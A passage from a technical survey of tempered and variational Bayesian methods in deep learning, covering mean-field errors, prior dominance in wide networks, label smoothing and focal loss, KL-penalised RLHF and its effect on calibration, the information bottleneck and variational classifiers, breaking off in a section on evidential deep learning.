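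More than 92% of the first model's curvature estimates were still within 10% of their starting value of 0.001 after fine-tuning. The standard deviation of most weights was therefore about 0.0003, which was determined mostly by the chosen k and starting value rather than by the data. The estimates did matter during reinforcement learning, where fixed noise of the same overall size performed worse than the standard method. This is evidence that IVON produces useful variation, but only weak evidence that the distribution approximates a posterior.

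*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies IVON to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. It reports better accuracy and calibration than AdamW, and also studies the effect of changing k after training. With m, h and δ fixed, changing k multiplies every variance by the same factor and leaves the means unchanged. Changing the KL weight before training can also change the means.

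### The mean-field error in two dimensions

Bayes by Backprop and IVON usually rely on the mean-field approximation, which ignores correlations between weights. The approximation's errors are systematic, and changing the temperature can only partly correct them.

In a linear model with two inputs and two weights, the exact posterior can be a normal distribution in which each weight has variance 1 and the two weights have correlation −0.9. This happens when the two inputs are nearly always equal, because the data then determine the sum of the weights much better than their difference.

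The mean-field distribution that minimises KL(q ‖ posterior) has the correct means. Each variance is the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix, here 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This is the variance one weight would have if the other were known exactly. The approximation is therefore much too narrow in weight space, which is the usual complaint about mean-field methods.

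Predictions depend on combinations of weights. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is w₁ + w₂, with an exact variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.20. For (1, −1), it is w₁ − w₂, with an exact variance of 3.8. The mean-field variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 for both.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
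| (1, −1) | 3.80 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 10 |

The approximation is nearly twice as uncertain as it should be for inputs like the training data, and far too certain for unfamiliar ones. The last column is for a cold or warm posterior, which multiplies every variance by T and leaves the means unchanged, so no single temperature corrects both predictions.

A KL weight works less cleanly because it does not change the prior. Suppose the prior variance of each weight was 1.9 and the two inputs were always equal in the data, which produces this same posterior. A KL weight of 0.5 corrects the variance for (1, 1), but it also moves the mean prediction from 94.7% to 97.3% of the least-squares value. For (1, −1), no finite KL weight is large enough to correct the variance.

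### How general the error is

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the example is typical of linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior that has the same variance in every direction. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, mean-field predictions have too little variance on average. But mean-field predictions have at least as much variance as the exact posterior's along the direction in which the training inputs vary most. They also do on average over the training inputs, and therefore over new inputs with the same covariance.

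They also show that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged across the principal directions of the exact posterior, is exactly 1. In the example, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. If the mean-field variance is too small in many directions, it must therefore be much too large in a few others, and those few can be the ones that matter for prediction.

The problem gets worse with more weights. Suppose that every input has length 1 and lies along the same diagonal direction, spread evenly over P weights. The prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the exact variance of a prediction to 0.01. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 99/P), which is 0.02 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024. In the larger model, the mean-field variance is still close to the prior variance, although the mean is correct. Cooling to T = 0.011 would bring the variance down to about 0.01. In a similar simulation with 1,024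 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field posterior at T = 1 predicted far worse than the MAP estimate, which has no spread.

They also tested standard regression datasets, using 500 fixed nonlinear functions of the inputs. On familiar test data, the mean-field approximation's predictions were closest to the exact posterior's at a T below 1, by every distance measure they tried. On unfamiliar data, the best T was higher, often above 1.

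The theory treated the prior and likelihood of these models as correct, so a cold posterior can predict better even when Bayes's rule needs no correction. Some of the small KL weights in the earlier table may have compensated for the mean-field approximation in this way. Such compensation can't explain the main experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled from the posterior without assuming independent weights.

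There is less evidence for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks with IVON on the same one-dimensional data, and the wider network had much wider uncertainty intervals around the data. They describe this result as preliminary. The effect could plausibly occur in larger networks too, because their loss tends to curve steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, and the same structure causes the problem in the linear case.

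### Prior dominance in wide networks

The mean-field approximation keeps the correct mean in a linear regression, but in a neural network with several layers it can get even the mean wrong.

A rough calculation shows how large the KL term can be. The 50-layer ImageNet network has 25.6 million weights. Going from uniform guesses over 1,000 classes to perfect predictions would lower the total training loss by about 8.9 million. If every weight's standard deviation fell to just half its prior value, the KL divergence would be at least 8.1 million. At T = 1, learning most weights precisely would therefore increase the KL term by more than it could reduce the training loss.

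Beau Coker and coauthors proved an extreme version of this in 2022. As a network becomes wider with the data held fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field normal approximation at T = 1 approach those of the prior. The theorem covers activation functions that are odd (changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output) and have bounded slope. This effect, which researchers call prior dominance, is a failure of the approximation, because the exact posterior predictions of an equally wide network still depend on the data.

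The obvious remedy is to lower T as the network grows. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, work out how fast it should fall for a simple network with one hidden layer of M units and no nonlinearity. They set

T = τ/M^c

with positive constants τ and c, and let M grow while the data stay fixed. At a width of 10,000, T is τ/100 for c = 1/2 and τ/10,000 for c = 1. Their theorem assumes uncorrelated inputs on a common scale and describes the prediction that the variational optimum approaches:

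| Schedule | Mean prediction | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2 | prior mean, 0 | prior variance |
| c = 1/2, τ below a threshold | between 0 and least squares | prior variance |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | least squares | prior variance |
| c = 1 | least squares | between 0 and prior variance |
| c above 1 | least squares | 0 |

(At c = 1/2 with τ at or above the threshold, the prediction stays at the prior.)

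The mean and variance change at different rates because different parts of the network produce them. At the optimum, at most one hidden unit has weights with non-zero means, and it produces the whole mean prediction. The KL divergence needed for a given mean prediction grows like √M, while the possible improvement in fit stays fixed, so T must fall like 1/√M. The variance is a sum of small contributions from all M units. The data affect each unit's variance only through a term proportional to 1/(MT), which vanishes unless T falls at least as fast as 1/M.

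Tempering multiplies the assumed noise variance by T. When T is of order 1/M, that variance is almost zero, so the mean prediction becomes the least-squares fit, with none of the exact posterior's shrinkage towards zero.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa illustrate this with 40 observations and two inputs. At one test point, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network has mean 1.03 and variance 0.25. The prior has mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the least-squares prediction is 2.05. The best schedule with c = 1/2 gives the correct mean but leaves the variance at 0.5. With c = 1 and τ = 2.62, the variance is correct but the mean is 2.05. They prove that no schedule of this form gives both the correct mean and the correct variance.

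This result weakens the case for earlier proposals to make T proportional to 1/M. Harvey and coauthors (2026), for example, multiply the log-likelihood by the ratio of parameters to examples. In this network, their rule leads to the least-squares mean. It also leads to a variance above the exact one when there are at least (d + 1)² examples, where d is the number of inputs. Their rule was designed for models in which the approximation preserves the mean, and in those models it does prevent the variance from returning to its prior value.

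The theory seems hard to reconcile with IVON's good results at T = 1. However, ImageNet is a large dataset, while the theorems hold the data fixed as the width grows. The theorems also describe the global minimum of the objective, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether gradient-based training reaches it. In the ImageNet experiment, IVON started every weight with a standard deviation of about 0.004, far below the prior's 0.125, around initial values like those of ordinary training. It may have found a good local solution rather than the global minimum. If so, T = 1 correctly describes the objective it used, but the distribution it found may not be the best mean-field approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

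Another remedy keeps T = 1 but measures the KL divergence between distributions over the functions the network computes, instead of between distributions over weights. When both distributions over functions come from distributions over weights, this divergence is never larger than the one between weights, because many weight settings compute the same function. The penalty is therefore weaker. But if the prior is specified directly on functions, the divergence can be infinite, and the objective then needs further modification before it can be minimised.

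## KL penalties on a model's predictions

The KL penalties in the previous section compare distributions over weights, or over the functions that the weights define. A KL penalty can instead compare the class probabilities that a single network predicts for an input with reference probabilities for the same input. This takes less computation and requires no distribution over weights. Whether such a penalty has a Bayesian interpretation depends on the other terms in the loss.

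### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Ordinary cross-entropy uses a target that gives the labelled class a probability of 1. Label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and coauthors introduced in 2015, takes a fraction ε of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the label is y and the network predicts p₁ to p_K, the loss for one example is

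−(1 − ε) log p_y − (ε/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The second term equals ε [KL(u ‖ p) + log K], where u is the uniform distribution. Dividing the loss by 1 − ε and dropping the constant gives the form in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025):

−log p_y + (ε/(1 − ε)) KL(u ‖ p)

At ε = 0.1, the weight on the divergence is 0.111. (If the loss also contains weight decay, the division changes its coefficient too.)

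The confidence penalty of Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracts a multiple c of the prediction's entropy from the cross-entropy. Since KL(p ‖ u) is log K minus that entropy, the loss is, up to a constant,

−log p_y + c KL(p ‖ u)

The two penalties differ only in the direction of the divergence. (Pereyra and colleagues' formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the divergence that should be a plus sign.) The table compares the penalties for ten classes when the top class has the probability shown and the other nine share the rest equally.

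| Probability of top class | KL(uniform ‖ prediction), label smoothing | KL(prediction ‖ uniform), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.9999 | 7.96 | 2.30 |

The label-smoothing divergence grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the confidence penalty's divergence never exceeds log 10, or 2.30, with ten classes. The same weight can therefore have very different effects. If a network can output any distribution for one example, minimizing the loss with a weight of 0.111 gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 under label smoothing and 0.999 under the confidence penalty.

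Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, consider label smoothing's infinite penalty on zero probabilities a defect for text generation, where most words are impossible at any given point in a sentence. They define a family of penalties with label smoothing at one end and the confidence penalty at the other, and find that most members perform about equally well with tuned weights. On a German-to-English translation benchmark, label smoothing raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 31.1 to 31.7, and the confidence penalty raised it to 31.6.

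### A Dirichlet prior that grows with the data

Label smoothing can be read as MAP estimation of the class probabilities. The usual prior for a list of probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ − 1). The excess αₖ − 1 acts like a number of earlier observations of class k, and the density is flat when every excess is zero. The smoothed loss, after division by 1 − ε, is the negative log posterior for one label under a Dirichlet prior with

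α − 1 = ε / (K(1 − ε))

for every class. With ε = 0.1 and K = 10 the excess is 0.011, so the prior counts as about a ninth of a label, spread over ten classes. The posterior mode for the labelled class is (1 + 0.011)/(1 + 0.111) = 0.91, which is the smoothed target. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, derive this correspondence, with a network that learns to output the mode for each input.

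Tempering the likelihood and smoothing the labels have different effects, as *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) illustrates with three classes. Raising the likelihood of one label to the power 2/3 (T = 1.5) flattens the density over predictions but leaves its peak at complete certainty. Label smoothing with ε = 1/2 moves the peak to 0.67 for the labelled class and 0.17 for each of the others.

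The prior implied by label smoothing keeps its influence as data accumulate, unlike an ordinary prior. If a training set contains the same image a thousand times, always with the same label, a fixed Dirichlet prior with an excess of 0.011 would give that label a posterior mode of 0.9999. The label-smoothing loss is still minimized at a probability of 0.91, because each copy of the image adds a ninth of a label to the prior as well as one label to the data.

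Unlike a prior over functions, this prior also places no condition on predictions for images outside the training set. Multiplying a prior over weights by all these Dirichlet factors and normalizing the product usually gives a valid prior over weights, but adding a training input changes that prior. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) considers treating a related output penalty as a log prior and warns that such a data-dependent prior is controversial.

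Training also does not produce a posterior. The value 0.91 is only the mode of the Dirichlet posterior, whose mean gives the labelled class a probability of 0.18. Someone who held this prior about each image separately would therefore forecast 0.18 after seeing one label. A network shares its weights across images, so it can learn more from the whole dataset, but label smoothing provides no distribution over functions from which to calculate the corresponding forecast.

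Zhang and Sabuncu also replace the uniform distribution with the predictions of an earlier copy of the network, which gives each image its own prior. They trained ten generations of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, with each generation after the first using only its predecessor's predictions as targets. Accuracy and log loss generally improved. These predictions are a strange prior because the first network learned from the same labels.

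### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ, so examples that the network already predicts confidently count for little. At γ = 3, an example with p_y = 0.9 has a weight of 0.001. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, prove that for a target distribution q and any γ of at least 1,

focal loss ≥ KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) − γ H(p)

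where H is the entropy. The right-hand side is cross-entropy with a confidence penalty of strength γ, and they use this to explain why focal loss reduces overconfidence. The bound is suggestive, but it does not make the two losses equivalent. When the target gives the label a probability of 1, focal loss is lowest at p_y = 1, just like cross-entropy, while the right-hand side is lowest at a less confident prediction.

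Minimizing focal loss on noisy labels gives the wrong forecast. If the first of two classes has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss at γ = 2 is lowest when the forecast for that class is about 0.69. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the expected loss is lowest at 0.86. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) points out that neither loss is a proper scoring rule.

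### What these losses do to calibration

A loss that lowers confidence should improve the calibration of an overconfident network and worsen that of a network with little overconfidence. Horowitz and Gal's October 2026 comparison mostly fits this expectation. They trained classifiers on eleven combinations of dataset and network, and chose each method's settings by log loss on validation data. The table gives the ECE for six of these combinations, before and after fitting a single logit temperature. The first three datasets contain images, Jannis and Covertype contain tables of measurements, and 20 Newsgroups contains text.

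| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal | Smoothing | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Focal, rescaled | Smoothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Jannis | 0.015 | 0.144 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| Covertype | 0.011 | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
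| 20 Newsgroups | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.027 |

Before rescaling, label smoothing had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in eight of the eleven combinations, and focal loss did in six. On Jannis and Covertype, where cross-entropy was already close to calibrated, focal loss raised the calibration error roughly tenfold. After rescaling, cross-entropy had the lowest ECE in five of the six rows, so fitting one number after training was enough to get most of the advantage.

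The choice of loss can also change what the network learns, so log loss can differ even after rescaling. On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2% and had a log loss of 0.636 after rescaling, compared with 0.731 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, with the network in the table, label smoothing had a worse log loss after rescaling than cross-entropy, at 0.219 compared with 0.186.

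Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that focal loss or label smoothing often gave the lowest ECE for a small network on CIFAR-10. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025), a study of seabed photographs, label smoothing often raised the ECE by making the classifier underconfident, until the researchers rescaled the logits.

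Huang, Lu and Zeng got better results with label smoothing in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025). They fine-tuned several language models on instruction-response pairs, with ε = 0 or 0.1, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Smoothing cut the ECE from 0.050 to 0.012 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on one of the datasets, and from 0.341 to 0.020 for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less in both cases. Smaller Llama 3 models benefited much less. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on a few tokens, which leaves little overconfidence to remove.

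### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities along an answer x gives a probability π(x) for the whole answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then fine-tune the language model to produce answers with a high reward r(x), while keeping it close to a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage. The quantity they maximise is

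J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The divergence has the same direction as in the confidence penalty, with the reference model in place of the uniform distribution. The first term is different, however. In the confidence penalty it was −log p_y, but here it is an average over the very distribution that training adjusts. The variational identity behind Bayes's rule therefore applies, with −r as the loss and β as the temperature, and gives

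J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where Z makes the probabilities in π* add up to one and

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

J is therefore highest at π = π*. The optimum, reference × exp(reward/β), has exactly the form of a tempered update, prior × exp(−loss/T).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers whose rewards differ by 1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the better answer, first when the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, and then when it makes the worse answer 100 times as likely as the better one.

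| β | Odds for the better answer, even reference | Probability, even reference | Probability, reference 100 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.525 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.995 |

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten. Unless the reward has a natural scale, no value of β therefore corresponds to T = 1 for a likelihood. Because π* is a distribution over answers, it does not describe uncertainty about the model's weights, and fine-tuning still produces a single setting of them.

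### Whether a reward is evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the resemblance to Bayes's rule explains why this method works. Without the KL term, the best model would always produce the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation and other tasks, where the text becomes less fluent and less varied. With the KL term, fine-tuning updates a prior, the reference model, on evidence from the reward. Raising J lowers KL(π ‖ π*), so the paper describes the training as variational inference and J as an ELBO.

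This view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer could, for instance, approximate the target without changing the weights, by generating many answers and discarding the unacceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues add that some methods achieve comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target, even though they are not equivalent to reward maximisation. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of KL-penalised training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) builds on this idea and treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

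The reward counts as evidence in Bayes's rule only if exp(r(x)/β) is proportional to the probability of some observation given x. Some rewards meet this condition, such as one that is zero for clean text and minus infinity for text with a curse word. With that reward, π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being clean, for any β.

For other rewards with an upper limit r_max, one can define an event that has probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β) given x and condition on it, but nobody has observed this event. In the two-answer example, the event has probability 0.37 given the worse answer at β = 1, and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The supposed evidence against that answer becomes far stronger when a developer lowers β, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the answer. A reward for short answers is a good instruction, but it need not be evidence of anything.

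Rewards learned from human comparisons have a better claim to count as evidence, since real people made the comparisons. Under the logistic formula that reward models commonly use, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-reward answer 73.1% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal model at β = 1 chooses that answer as often as people do, and β = 0.1 amounts to counting the preference ten times. The comparisons are still data about what people like, which may differ from what is true. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for preferences, and that annotators in two projects agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. They also say that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing training settings.

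They mention one experimental finding that the Bayesian view has yet to explain: during RLHF, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula for π* partly explains this. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum at a given β has an expected reward σ²/β higher than the reference model's and a divergence of σ²/(2β²) from it. The gain in reward is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence. However, this calculation compares optima at different values of β, whereas the finding describes how reward and divergence change together during a training run.

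Korbak and colleagues convincingly explain what the KL term does. For most rewards, however, the update is generalised Bayes, and the developer chooses the distribution π* through r and β. Calling π* a posterior gives no reason to expect its probabilities to match how often answers are correct.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

The optimum can lose calibration even when the reference model is calibrated. For example, if the model cannot tell apart a set of questions where answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%, a calibrated reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, and the optimal odds for A are 1.5 × exp(0.2/β). The model then gives A a probability of 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1, although A is correct only 60% of the time.

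Measurements on real models are consistent with this. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

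Asking a model to state its confidence does not avoid the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) reported that reasoning models mostly state a few high confidence values, and continue to do so throughout reinforcement learning. The paper proves that training hardly updates confidence values that the model rarely produces. The formula for π* suggests a similar difficulty. If the reference model states "60%" once in a million answers, the reward for that statement must exceed the reward for the alternatives by about 13.8β for π* to produce it half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore added a supervised stage that spreads out the stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning algorithms, this stage reduced calibration errors and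 kept accuracy about the same.

Calibration also depends on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) compares several rewards on three small language models. Models rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left the models well calibrated, as expected from a proper scoring rule. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not damage calibration when the reward penalizes misstated confidence.

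Several other papers from 2026 reach the same general conclusion. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can worsen further after reinforcement learning, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes significant damage to next-token calibration from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Mattei and Loureiro also name chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a cause. These statements mostly summarise overlapping sets of earlier experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

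*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a model trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated about the meaning of its answers, on data like its training data, if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. This prediction covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For models trained with RLHF or with rewards for verifiably correct answers, the paper's theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but does not rule it out.

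Supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence by itself. Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of open models were visibly more overconfident on MMLU than the base models. They attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the fine-tuning data, in which case the theory's prediction would not apply to those questions. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant usually combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much the KL-penalised stage alone worsens calibration. Measuring that would require fine-tuning the same supervised model with the same reward at several values of β.

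## Distributions over hidden features and class probabilities

A classifier can also output a distribution for each input, over its hidden features or over the class probabilities, while each network weight keeps a single value. The training losses still combine an expected loss with a weighted KL divergence. But each KL term applies to one example or one class instead of the whole dataset, which changes the meaning of its coefficient.

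### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, split a classifier into two networks. An encoder turns the input x into a distribution q(z | x) over a list of features z, usually a normal distribution. A decoder q(y | z) then predicts the label from features drawn from that distribution. Training minimises the average over examples of

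E_{q(z|x)}[−log q(y | z)] + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ r(z))

where r(z) is a reference distribution shared by all inputs, such as a standard normal.

The motivation is information theory, not Bayesian inference. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the input. Ideally, the features would contain a lot of information about the label and little else about the input. Computing these quantities for a network is usually too hard, but the two terms of the loss bound them. Averaged over the data,

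expected −log q(y | z) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y; Z)

expected KL(q(z | x) ‖ r) ≥ I(X; Z)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. The first bound is exact when the decoder gives the true label probabilities for each z, and the second when the features, pooled over all inputs, follow r. Raising β makes the encoder discard more of the input, at some cost in predicting the label.

Papers differ on which term β multiplies. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes that Alemi and colleagues moved β from the label term, where the original information bottleneck had it, to the input term. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) puts it back on the label term, so a large β in that paper preserves more information.

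### Whether β is a temperature

For one example and a fixed decoder, the loss has the form that leads to generalised Bayes. The best distribution over features is r(z) q(y | z)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one, which is a tempered posterior with prior r and temperature T = β. However, computing it requires the label y, and the encoder receives only x. The best it can do is average the log-likelihood over the labels that such an input might have:

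q*(z | x) ∝ r(z) exp( (1/β) Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | z) )

The best encoder's distribution over z equals the tempered posterior only if x determines the label. Suppose z is either A or B, with equal probability under r, and the decoder gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. For an image that always belongs to class 1, the best encoder chooses A with probability 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 1/2. For an image whose labels are evenly split, it chooses A with probability 0.5 at any β. The formula does not include the number of training images, so the spread of z cannot reflect a shortage of data.

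The case β = 1, where one would expect Bayes's rule, is useless for classification. The loss is then an upper bound on −log ∫ r(z) q(y | z) dz, which is the log loss of a forecast that ignores the input. More generally, features computed from x alone cannot contain more information about y than about x, so the two bounds above give

average loss ≥ H(Y) + (β − 1) I(X; Z)

When β is 1 or higher, an encoder can do no better than to output r(z) for every image, with the decoder predicting the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, the lowest loss is then log 10, or 2.303. The method can learn to distinguish the classes only when β is below 1.

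This argument assumes that, once x is known, z contains no further information about y. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the original method and its neural-network version both make this assumption, and shows how to drop it. The assumption holds automatically in a classifier whose encoder receives only x.

A variational autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the special case Y = X with β = 1. The encoder receives the same data that the likelihood describes, so q(z | x) approximates a real posterior and β is a real temperature. In a classifier, β is better understood as the weight of the penalty for keeping information about the input.

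### Softmax cross-entropy as a latent-variable model

A bound on the log loss of a forecast that does use x needs no KL term at all. Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen (2023), in *Variational Classification*, assume that nature first picks a class y, then features z, then an input x. Prediction runs in the opposite direction, p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z) q(z | x) dz, and Jensen's inequality gives

log p(y | x) ≥ E_{q(z|x)}[log p(y | z)]

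Ordinary softmax cross-entropy is a special case of this bound under two assumptions. The encoder must output a single point, z = f(x), which is the input to the network's final layer. Within each class, the features must also follow a distribution of the form

p(z | y) = h(z) exp(z·w_y + c_y)

with the same function h for every class. Normal distributions with equal covariances are one example. Bayes's rule then gives

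p(y | z) = exp(z·w_y + b_y) / Σₖ exp(z·wₖ + bₖ), where b_y = c_y + log p(y)

because h(z) cancels. This is the usual softmax layer. For two equally common classes whose single feature is normal with variance 1 around −1 and 1, the log odds for the second class are 2z. The layer therefore gives that class a probability of 0.73 at z = 0.5 and 0.98 at z = 2.

Cross-entropy does not force trained features to follow these distributions. If they did, the softmax outputs would match the label frequencies among inputs with the same features. When each training input has only one label, the bound is highest if the encoder sends every member of a class to the same point, where the final layer gives that class the highest probability. The features then no longer distinguish a typical 7 from an ambiguous one.

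Dhuliawala and colleagues trained classifiers with two features on the MNIST handwritten digits and plotted the features. Under cross-entropy, the features did not follow the assumed distributions, but they did not collapse completely either. The researchers tentatively attribute the incomplete collapse to weight decay, early stopping and the continuity of the encoder.

The proposed remedy adds to the loss β times the KL divergence of each class's actual feature distribution from the assumed one. Because the density of the actual features is unknown, an extra classifier for each class is trained to distinguish them from samples of the assumed distribution, and its log odds estimate the log density ratio in the KL divergence. In the MNIST plots, the features then spread out to cover the assumed distributions.

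The match is still imperfect. For inputs with a single label, the optimal feature distribution for class y is proportional to p(z | y) p(y | z)^(1/β). This is a tempered update with T = β, but its "prior" already depends on the label, so the label counts more than once. In the two-class example at β = 1, the true log odds among training inputs would be 4z, while the softmax layer computes 2z. At z = 0.5, the softmax layer would output 0.73 for a class whose frequency there is 0.88. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal distributions are too peaked and leave a better objective to future work.

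### Calibration of variational classifiers

Despite this flaw, the added term improved calibration in every comparison on standard image datasets.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, variational | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.2% | 96.3% | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 93.2% | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.3% | 80.3% | 0.111 | 0.048 |
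| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 59.3% | 0.123 | 0.074 |

The KL term has two parts, one that pulls features towards likely values and one that rewards spread. Using only the first part gave a higher ECE than cross-entropy in four of the five rows, so the gain in calibration depends on the second part.

None of these networks used a logit temperature, which can remove much of the difference between losses, as Horowitz and Gal's comparison showed. The results on artificially corrupted images are more persuasive because the variational classifier had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy even after a logit temperature fitted on clean images. It also did better than unscaled cross-entropy on two natural shifts. In classifying whether one sentence follows from another, its ECE on text from new sources was 0.034, compared with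 0.073 for cross-entropy, with the same accuracy. On tissue images from new hospitals, its ECE was 0.018, compared with 0.084, although that experiment used only 1,000 training images and the results varied widely between runs.

The method did not help detect unfamiliar images. After training on CIFAR-10, Dhuliawala and colleagues measured how often a familiar image received a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The rate was 93% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, compared with 92% for cross-entropy, and 86% when they were CIFAR-100 images, compared with 88%. The structure the method adds describes how features vary within known classes, so there is little reason to expect it to help detect images from outside those classes.

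### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning puts the distribution on the class probabilities. For each input, the network outputs K positive numbers α₁ to α_K, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities π. The forecast for class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the K parameters. A large S means a narrow distribution, and many papers use K/S, called vacuity, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Computing the forecast and the vacuity takes a single pass through the network, with no sampling of weights.

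Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive a training loss from a tempered posterior. Take a Dirichlet prior with parameters α₀ and one label y, whose likelihood is π_y. The tempered posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with 1/T added to the parameter of the labelled class. By the identity behind generalised Bayes, the network's Dirichlet q comes closest to this target when it minimises the evidential loss for that example:

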